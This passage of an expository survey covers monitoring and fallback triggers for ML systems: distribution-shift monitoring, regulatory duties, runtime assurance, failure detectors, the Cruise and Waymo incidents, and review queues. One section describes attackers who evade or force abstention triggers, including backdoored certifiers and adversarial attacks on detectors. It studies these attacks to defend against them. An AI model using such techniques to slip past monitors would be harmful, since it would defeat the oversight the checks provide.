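Badea and colleagues recommend checking the X-ray machines and image-preparation software when the features change, and using human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier model when there is evidence of harm. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, because either can cause the same shift but only the faults call for a repair. They reproduce the observed changes on old labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it.

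The strongest response is to suspend the model and send every film to radiologists, if there are enough of them. The hospital can then use their reports as labels from the new conditions to choose a new threshold. By the earlier calculation, it needs at least 299 accepted films without an error to support a 1% limit. Raising the threshold at once adds less work for radiologists, but after a shift the score may no longer rank errors well enough for this to help.

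None of these responses can undo the answers used before the alarm. In the example with five labels a day, suppose the error rate on accepted films rises from 1% to 4% and the monitor needs 116 labels to detect the rise. By then the hospital has used 2,300 answers, with about 69 more errors than at the old rate. It can have radiologists reread the recent films, which may still help a patient whose cancer is growing slowly but not one whose collapsed lung needed treatment that day. Holding back each batch until it passes a test would prevent this, but every patient would have to wait.

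A batch monitor can therefore support the assumption that a threshold still works when conditions change, but only for cases that come after the alarm. Patients seen before the alarm have to rely on the trigger applied to each film.

### Monitoring duties in the EU and the US

EU law requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, they must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data must allow them to check that the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Companies that already run a monitoring system under certain other EU product laws can add these elements to it.

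Article 72 doesn't specify a statistical test, an acceptable error rate or a maximum delay. It places the duty on the provider, but the hospital usually holds the films and diagnoses, and the article states only that hospitals and other users "may" supply data.

A template for the plan could fill in some of this detail. The original Act (reproduced in *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu) required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027, and the template will be part of guidance instead of a binding act.

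The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been gathering evidence on the same problem. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observes that many medical AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how they will behave in changing conditions. It asks companies and hospitals what prompts them to examine a device more closely, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request is neither draft nor final guidance, though Yoo and Bailey point out in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that earlier draft guidance had already set out expectations for monitoring. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association replied that the FDA should concentrate on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of resources and infrastructure for monitoring.

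## Attackers who evade or set off the trigger

An outside attacker alters a hospital's films deliberately, unlike the accidental changes caused by new machines and diseases, to either evade the trigger or set it off. In evasion, the attacker gets the system to accept a harmful input, such as the altered film in the earlier insurance example. In forced triggering, the attacker gets the system to reject a harmless input, so the backup has to handle it. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, covered in a later section, requires high-risk systems to resist such interference.

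### What forced handovers cost

Forced triggering can do harm even though the system fails in the direction its designers chose, as Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz explain in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021). Each forced handover replaces the model's answer with the backup's, and adds the backup's work to what the model has already done. This makes the answers worse if the backup is a weaker model, and takes up a person's time if the backup is a person. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 films a day and hands over 5% of them to a radiologist, who needs three minutes for each, or 2.5 hours in total. An attacker who gets another 50 films rejected doubles the radiologist's work by tampering with only 5% of the films, and other patients wait longer. Overloaded reviewers may also make more mistakes, as a later section describes.

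Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that sends doubtful apps to human reviewers. An attacker who forced many apps into review would delay everyone's updates. The same method can also target one person. If a login system refuses access whenever its confidence is low, an attacker can lock a user out by lowering the system's confidence for that user.

The experiments used a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input could alter the model's answer. The system abstains when the proof fails. An attacker who tampered with the model's training could make the system abstain on inputs carrying a chosen mark. The share of answers with a proof fell by up to 95 percentage points on marked inputs but hardly changed on ordinary ones, so routine testing would not reveal the problem. Existing defences against such tampering had little effect.

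When a system chooses between several backups, an attacker can also influence which one it chooses. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that send cases to a less reliable backup or overload a particular one, and proposes a training method to resist them.

### How far small changes degrade detectors

Ordinary benchmarks don't include attacks, so a detector's rank on them is no evidence that it resists attack. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) notes that OpenOOD, for example, covers only natural shifts and corruptions.

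Mirzaei and Mathis tested several detectors, including their own method, AROS, against both kinds of attack in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024). The table shows AUROCs for telling CIFAR-100 images from familiar CIFAR-10 ones. For the last column, they altered images from both datasets to mislead the detector, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

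| Detector | Designed to resist attacks | Unaltered images | Random noise | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | No | 0.879 | 0.562 | 0.042 |
| CSI | No | 0.922 | 0.547 | 0.036 |
| ALOE | Yes | 0.788 | 0.545 | 0.161 |
| RODEO | Yes | 0.756 | 0.586 | 0.378 |
| AROS | Yes | 0.882 | 0.843 | 0.801 |

Random noise reduced most detectors almost to guessing. Deliberate changes did more damage, pushing AUROC close to 0, which means the detectors rated nearly every unfamiliar image as more familiar than nearly every familiar one. The simpler scores also failed, with AUROC falling from 0.879 to 0.000 for softmax confidence and from 0.885 to 0.043 for the Mahalanobis score. Much smaller changes can be enough. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports a substantial drop in performance when no pixel changes by more than one brightness step.

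These tests altered both kinds of image at once, so they don't measure evasion and forced triggering separately. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) also tests each kind of change alone, which is more useful to a designer who is more worried about one than the other.

Across 15 pairs of datasets, AROS's average AUROC fell only from 0.820 to 0.740 under attack, while the next most robust method fell to 0.444. This result holds only for the attacks that Mirzaei and Mathis tried. Two earlier defences, ATOM and ACET, looked robust until other researchers attacked them with better-adapted methods.

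### Guaranteed limits on confidence

A mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks someone has tried. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein developed one for unfamiliar images in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Their method, GOOD, computes an upper limit on the classifier's confidence that holds for every image made by changing each pixel of an unfamiliar image by no more than a set amount.

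The calculation replaces each pixel value with a range and works out the resulting range at each layer of the network. Suppose a classifier has two pixels, a and b, and the gap between its two logits is 2a − 3b. For an unfamiliar image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the confidence is about 60%. If each pixel can change by up to 0.01, then a lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and b between 0.19 and 0.21. The gap is at most 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.45, so no permitted change can push the confidence above about 61%.

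In a deep network the ranges widen at each layer, because the calculation assumes that every value takes its worst case at once. GOOD therefore trains the network to keep the final upper limit on confidence low for a large collection of outlier images. For one picture of a chimpanzee, Bitterwolf and colleagues could guarantee that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence stayed below 22.7% (the minimum is 10%) if no pixel value changed by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps.

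Enforcing the limit made GOOD worse at detecting unaltered outliers. When it enforced the limit on all its training outliers, the ordinary AUROC for CIFAR-100 images was 0.700, compared with 0.924 for outlier exposure, which provides no guarantee. A guaranteed AUROC counts a pair as correct only if the familiar image's confidence exceeds the upper limit on the unfamiliar image's confidence. Enforcing the limit on only the easiest 80% of training outliers raised the ordinary AUROC to 0.856 but lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 0.542 to 0.423. On the easier task of distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, with a classifier trained on house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC reached 0.981 at a radius of 0.03.

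GOOD also works only with fairly shallow networks, which limits accuracy. ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein introduced in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021), avoids this by adding a second, smaller network. The small network estimates the probability q that an input is familiar, and the system mixes the classifier's answer with an even spread over the K labels:

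p(label) = q · (classifier's probability) + (1 − q) / K

The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so the confidence can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. If q stays below 0.3 for every permitted change to a knee film, the confidence with two labels stays below 65%, and a system with a threshold of 0.9 hands the film over. Only the small network needs the range calculation, so the classifier can have any design. The mixture also removes the overconfidence far from the training data that Hein's group had proved for ReLU networks.

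The table compares CIFAR-10 classifiers on pictures of house numbers, at a radius of 0.01.

| Method | Classifier's accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| GOOD (easiest 80%) | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

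ProoD's guarantee barely reduces accuracy or ordinary detection performance, but it is weak. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the guaranteed AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was only 0.197. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method can guarantee a useful error rate at a fixed threshold, which a working trigger needs.

Neither method protects familiar inputs. An attacker can still alter an ordinary chest X-ray so that the system rejects it or the classifier confidently gives the wrong diagnosis. Meinke and colleagues left these cases out because training a classifier to resist changes to familiar images usually makes it less accurate.

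### Why detection is about as hard as classification

Many researchers hoped to handle altered familiar inputs by detecting and rejecting them, which sounds easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that it is not much easier. Call a detector robust on a film at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

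1. Run the detector on the film. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the film for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

Suppose ε is 8 and a film is a single number. The original is 100, and the attacker changes it to 104, which the detector rejects. The search covers 100 to 108, so it will always find a value the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original. If it finds 107 instead, the detector's label for 107 must be right, because 107 is within 8 of the original. The same reasoning shows why a code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one.

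The construction also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best classifier at that distance reached 30%. The more likely explanation is that the detectors' tests were too weak. Most used fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

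The theorem leaves room for some progress, because the search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so a fast robust detector might exist even if no fast robust classifier does. The detector also covers twice the distance that the classifier does, which is a gain. The proof only works if the distance between two inputs is never more than the sum of their distances to a third, and the usual way of measuring a sticker or patch on an image doesn't have this property. The theorem is also about altered versions of inputs that the model should classify, so it doesn't show that recognising a knee film is hard.

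This definition also doesn't address forced triggering, because it counts rejecting an altered film as a success. A detector that rejected every altered film would be perfect by this definition, but an attacker could then send any film to the radiologist by altering it.

### Abstaining when an attacker adds inputs

Another line of theory limits what an attacker can achieve by adding inputs to a stream, however strange those inputs are. In the model that Goel, Hanneke and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), a system receives T inputs one at a time. Clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, and the attacker can insert any number of others. The system answers or abstains on each input, then learns the correct label. Its error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of abstentions on clean inputs. Abstentions on inserted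 inputs don't count, but the system isn't told which inputs were inserted. Unlike in PQ learning, it can't examine a whole batch before responding.

Suppose a film is abnormal if its brightness exceeds an unknown cut-off, and clean films are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the system can't abstain, an attacker can force a mistake on every inserted film by choosing brightness values that earlier films haven't settled. A system that can abstain can track the gap in which the cut-off might lie. While the gap is wide, each film inside it splits it in two, and the system answers as if the cut-off were in the larger part. If that answer is wrong, the cut-off is in the smaller part, so every mistake at least halves the gap. After ten mistakes the gap is narrower than 1/1,000, and the system abstains on any film inside it. It then abstains on average on fewer than one in 1,000 clean films, however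 many films the attacker inserts.

This strategy uses the distribution of clean films. For that case, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) that, for any β > 0 the designer chooses,

mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

average abstentions on clean inputs ≤ 2T / β

where d is the VC dimension of the possible rules. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, setting β to 10,000 allows about 320 mistakes and 2 clean abstentions, while setting it to 100 allows about 160 mistakes and 200 clean abstentions.

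Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that when the system doesn't know the clean distribution, its total error must grow at least in proportion to √T in the worst case, even when d is 1. Blanchard and colleagues found the exact trade-off for an attacker who fixes the inserted inputs in advance, which is about T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) clean abstentions for any 0 ≤ α < 1. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 1 and T = 10,000, the system could aim for 100 of each, or for 10 mistakes and 1,000 clean abstentions.

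These results assume that one rule from a known class gives every correct label, which is rarely true of diagnoses. They also assume that an attacker who sets off the trigger does no harm. That assumption fits one of Blanchard and colleagues' examples, a processor that either predicts which way a program will branch or waits. In a hospital, however, a radiologist must spend time on every film that an attacker inserts and the system rejects.

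### When the operator abuses abstention

The organisation that runs the model can misuse the trigger too. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Openly refusing them might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes the model "uncertain" about them and sends them into a slow, demanding review until they give up.

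The researchers showed that a lender could retrain a model to do this without losing accuracy. In a test on credit data, they targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of applicants. Retraining lowered the model's confidence in these cases, but its predictions stayed the same often enough that overall accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 91.7% before, so an audit that checked only accuracy would not detect the change.

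Calibration gives the lender away. If a model reports 60% confidence for applicants it judges correctly 94% of the time, its doubt is not genuine. In the credit test, the expected calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, and the gap in the affected confidence range was 0.114. But a lender may refuse to show an auditor its model, or may invent the confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data:

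1. The lender commits to one model, which it can't swap later.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that the confidence scores came from it.
4. The protocol sorts the cases by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each range. It reveals only whether every gap is below a public limit.

For the credit model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case, or 7 minutes for 1,000 cases. For a large image classifier, it took about 333 seconds per case, so 1,000 cases would take nearly four days.

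The auditor's cases have to include enough of the people the lender is targeting, and detection got worse as the researchers removed those people from the cases. An honest lender's model can also fail if it is badly calibrated, so a failure is a reason to investigate and not proof of intent. The check covers only confidence, so a lender who used a novelty score to turn people away could still pass it.

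## Automatic backups and the time they need

A film that the X-ray system rejects can wait for a radiologist, but a car or drone keeps moving after its trigger fires. Its first backup is therefore usually another program, even if remote staff can help later. That program has to take over while the machine can still reach safety.

### The Simplex pattern

Many such systems follow a pattern called Simplex, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. A capable controller, often too complex to verify, normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified controller serves as the backup. A decision module monitors the machine and switches between the two. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, also covers this kind of switching.

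The decision module has to determine which states are recoverable. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state is recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from that state onward. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 5 m away hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is not recoverable because no brakes could stop it in time. Because the module checks the state only at intervals, it has to switch to the backup slightly early. A common safety margin is the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

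Verifying the backup in advance limits how capable it can be. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks at run time can replace this verification. The backup can then be a neural network too, as in their case study on preventing collisions between F-16 aircraft.

### Stopping in time

For a car whose backup is to brake, the distance needed to stop is

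v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and a is the deceleration. Suppose the obstacle comes into view 50 m ahead.

| Speed | Delay | Deceleration | Distance needed | Stops within 50 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 13 m | Yes |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 43 m | Yes |
| 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 63 m | No |
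| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² (wet road) | 77 m | No |

In the last two rows, the car hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. The model's uncertainty could be the same in all four rows, so a threshold on uncertainty alone can't determine when the car should brake. Averaging the score over several camera images would reduce false alarms, but at 20 m/s the car travels another 20 m for every second it waits.

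No simple formula gives the states from which a walking robot can still recover its balance. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated runs to predict whether a balancing controller could still save a humanoid robot from falling. Their monitor switches to that controller when recovery looks doubtful or the prediction is too uncertain. They tested it in simulation on a normal walking controller and on one with severe sensor noise and blackouts.

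| Walking controller | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Faulty sensors | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Faulty sensors | 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the normal controller, the monitor predicted every fall in advance, so the remaining falls happened despite a warning. Under the strongest pushes, the monitor confidently predicted failure an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. That may be enough time to soften a fall, but far too little to ask a person for help.

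### Planning so that a fallback stays possible

A controller can also avoid states from which its backup couldn't recover. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed a planner that does this for machines that rely on a neural network for vision. It needs a recovery region, where the machine can stay safe without the network. For a drone, this could be the ground in an empty field. At each time step, the planner works as follows:

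1. Estimate the machine's position using the vision network.
2. Plan a normal path, and a fallback path that reaches the recovery region without the network.
3. Make the first action of both paths the same, and take it.
4. If the alarm sounds at the next step, follow the rest of the fallback path. Otherwise plan again.

Because the two paths share their first action, the fallback path is still available one step later. The planner also allows for wind and for vision errors up to a chosen tolerance. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip where it was not allowed to land, such as a busy road. It slowed down and stayed within reach of the near side until it found a safe path to the far side. With a planner that looked for a fallback only after the vision failed, the drone crash-landed in the strip.

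The alarm uses an ordinary novelty score, with a threshold calibrated on runs in which the vision network fails. For each run, the designer records the score when the vision error first exceeds the tolerance. Suppose there are 99 such scores and the alarm sounds at or above the fifth lowest. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the alarm then has a 5% chance of missing a new fault from the same conditions. Unlike calibration on familiar inputs alone, this method limits misses, but it will cause many false alarms if the score doesn't separate faults from normal operation well.

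If n is the number of recorded faults and δ the chosen risk, Sinha and colleagues proved that

probability of staying safe for the whole run ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV

TV measures how much the faults in use differ from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 99 recorded faults, δ = 5% and a TV of 0, the guarantee is 94%. If TV is 0.2, the guarantee falls to 74%. The designer usually can't calculate TV in advance. The guarantee also assumes that the machine can find a fallback path at the start and that the measurements used by the backup are always accurate.

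They tested the method on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of a runway's centre line. They had trained its vision network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. The backup braked the aircraft to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the miss rate in 900 test runs stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a 5% limit on misses. With a 10% limit, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the backup stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The other stops were unnecessary, and the system can't return to normal operation after an alarm.

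### Letting a language model choose the backup

A landing site chosen in advance may be on fire when a drone needs it. A language model can recognise such problems, but it may take too long to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines a fast detector with a slow language model. The detector compares each scene with earlier flights and can run 20 times a second. When it raises an alarm, the language model is used to decide whether to continue or switch to a backup, and which backup to use. Meanwhile, the planner keeps several backups within reach, usually by slowing the drone.

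In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the recovery area that the language model chose. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that planned a recovery only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. The simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds. In the team's hardware timings with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. With GPT-4's delay and the same 50 m of visibility, the car in the earlier example would have to drive below 10 km/h on a dry road.

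GPT-4 was less accurate when asked to answer more quickly, without step-by-step reasoning. When tested on unusual scenes for an air taxi, it called for a backup in 65% of the dangerous scenes, compared with 89% when it reasoned step by step.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does its slow work before an alarm. During normal flight, it queries vision-language models for possible landing sites and likely hazards, which takes about 4 to 16 seconds per query on a drone. After an alarm, it takes 0.011 seconds to check a scene for those hazards and 1.28 seconds to plan a path. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the most accurate version of the hazard check recognised 82% of the unsafe scenes.

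A system also needs a default action for when the model doesn't give a usable answer. The ship controller in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) holds the ship's position and notifies the remote operations centre if the vision-language model times out or gives an invalid reply. The controller acts only after a separate alarm, so it can't help with hazards that the alarm misses.

### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

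Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed at 30% to 60% of tasks they weren't trained on, so treating every unfamiliar task as a failure would interrupt many runs that were going well. SAFE instead trains a detector on the model's internal features from successful and failed runs. On new tasks in simulation, the detector's average AUROC for telling failures from successes was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. SAFE sets the detector's threshold using only successful runs, so its guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures.

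Other methods are designed to act earlier. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses uncertainty to steer a robot arm away from situations that its internal model can't predict well.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured whether alarms come early enough to help. They saved a simulated robot arm's state every few steps, then restarted it many times from each saved state with different responses. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

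In one test, 14 of 66 failed runs had a point from which the robot could recover by continuing. That rose to 33 if it paused, released any object and backed away before continuing. In those 33 runs, the last recoverable point typically came at step 64 of 220, but a monitor that detected lack of movement raised its alarm at step 133 on average. In another test, the same manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

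### False alarms as a hazard

A backup that is safe in itself can still cause harm if it activates unnecessarily. Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars makes one unnecessary stop a day, and one stop in 10,000 leads another driver to crash into the car. These stops would cause a crash about every ten days. Frequent checks make false alarms hard to avoid. A detector that runs 20 times a second with a 5% false-alarm rate per check raises about one false alarm every second.

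If the system returns control from the backup as soon as the score improves, a score near the threshold can make it switch back and forth. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module switches back only when the machine is safe and stable. Designers can also set a stricter threshold for returning control than for switching to the backup. The aircraft planner never switches back, so each false alarm ends the trip.

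Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms are tolerable for a robot arm whose backup is to stop and start again. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the time used by a typical successful run. Immediately stopping a run that will fail saves about 0.23, because the run would otherwise continue until it timed out. Stopping a good run adds about 1.2, for the reset and the new attempt. If 14% of runs fail, even a detector that catches every failure does more harm than good once it interrupts more than about 3% of the good runs.

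The monitor that watched for lack of movement interrupted 7.25% of good runs, when at most 1% was acceptable. Counting only resets and lost time, no monitor was clearly better than none in the two main tests. But every failure in these tests was a harmless timeout. Where a failure could injure someone, a designer should accept many more false alarms.

Tests on real robots are often too small to measure such low rates. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a packing robot whose monitor caught 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15. The monitor triggered no unnecessary recoveries in 40 trials, but a true rate of 7% per trial would still give that result 5% of the time.

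### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, it stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her forward. NBC Bay Area puts the distance at about 20 feet (6 m).

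Pulling over is a reasonable backup after many collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another one. It was the wrong choice with a person on the ground in the car's path. According to Cruise's description of the defect, quoted in an investigation document from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Cruise recalled all 950 vehicles that NHTSA lists as affected, and Fortune (2023) reports that the updated software keeps the car stationary in similar cases.

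The car had already stopped, so more time to brake would not have prevented the dragging. The choice of backup depended on software interpreting the collision correctly. Designers therefore need to test how a system chooses between backups, including in situations where its usual choice is dangerous.

### When the model and the backup fail together

A backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the main model. Suppose the model fails on one input in 1,000, and the backup on one in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of the model's failures come from a dirty camera that the backup also uses, and that the backup always fails in those cases. Both then fail on about one input in 9,000, which is about 11 times as often. Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures.

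The trigger can share the same weakness. In AESOP's hardware test, one object detector described the scene for both the fast alarm and the slow language model. If it missed a person on the landing pad, neither could detect the danger. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared faults in sensing, models or timing can undermine both the check on an action and the fallback.

Running two copies of the same network doesn't solve this, because both make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The aircraft's backup follows this advice, since it needs only the speed from internal sensors to brake, not the camera. A hospital that uses a larger classifier as its backup has less protection if both models were trained on the same films, because they may miss the same small tumours.

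## Human reviewers as the backup

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the city's congestion. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

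Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, with no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

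The stalled cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a fault in the cars' software. He thinks Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, and that an earthquake could leave thousands of them blocking the roads. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it did not pause the service at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

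Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask remote staff for help less often. That is reasonable if the staff were nearly always confirming what the car already planned to do, but it removes some human checks when the streets are unusually chaotic.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time, the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*).

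### When many cases need help at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). One assistant for every 43 cars can be enough if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute, independently of the others. The cars would make an average of 10 requests a minute, and fewer than two minutes in every thousand would have more than 20 requests. If a blackout raises the chance to 20% for a third of the cars, the average rises to about 73 requests a minute.

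The same can happen with any trigger. A new disease or a faulty software update affects many cases in the same way, so a system that correctly detects its uncertainty will abstain on all of them together. Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025) points out that a company can't order more human operators from a cloud provider the way it can order more computing power.

A simple queue shows how quickly delays grow. Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 60 cases an hour, in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. If λ cases arrive per hour, and λ is below 60, the average time from a case's arrival to the reviewer's decision is

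1 / (60 − λ) hours

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Chance that a case takes over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 3 minutes | Under 0.01% |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour | 61% |
| 80 | 100% | Keeps rising | Approaches 100% |

At 80 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by 20 cases an hour. If the system receives 1,000 cases an hour, arrivals reach 80 when coverage falls from 96% to 92%, which would look like a small change on a risk-coverage curve.

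The delay also continues after the event ends. After three hours at 80 arrivals an hour, about 60 cases are waiting, so a new one waits about an hour. When arrivals return to 40 an hour, the reviewer needs about three more hours to clear the backlog.

A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average time at 80 arrivals to 1.8 minutes. But at the normal 40 arrivals, both reviewers would be idle two-thirds of the time. An organisation therefore has to pay for spare capacity or have a way to call people in quickly. KQED reports that California limits one such delay by requiring operators of driverless cars, from 1 July 2026, to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

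Real queues can be worse than the formula predicts. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Stalled cars can also create new requests by trapping the cars behind them. Smith adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

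The designer also has to decide what happens to cases that nobody can review in time. A hospital can review the most urgent films first and let the others wait. A car in the middle of a junction can't wait safely, so its operator may have to take cars off the road before the review queue fills up.

### Alert fatigue

A reviewer who responds quickly can still give a wrong answer or dismiss a correct warning. Senator Markey's office reports that every driverless-car company it questioned claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

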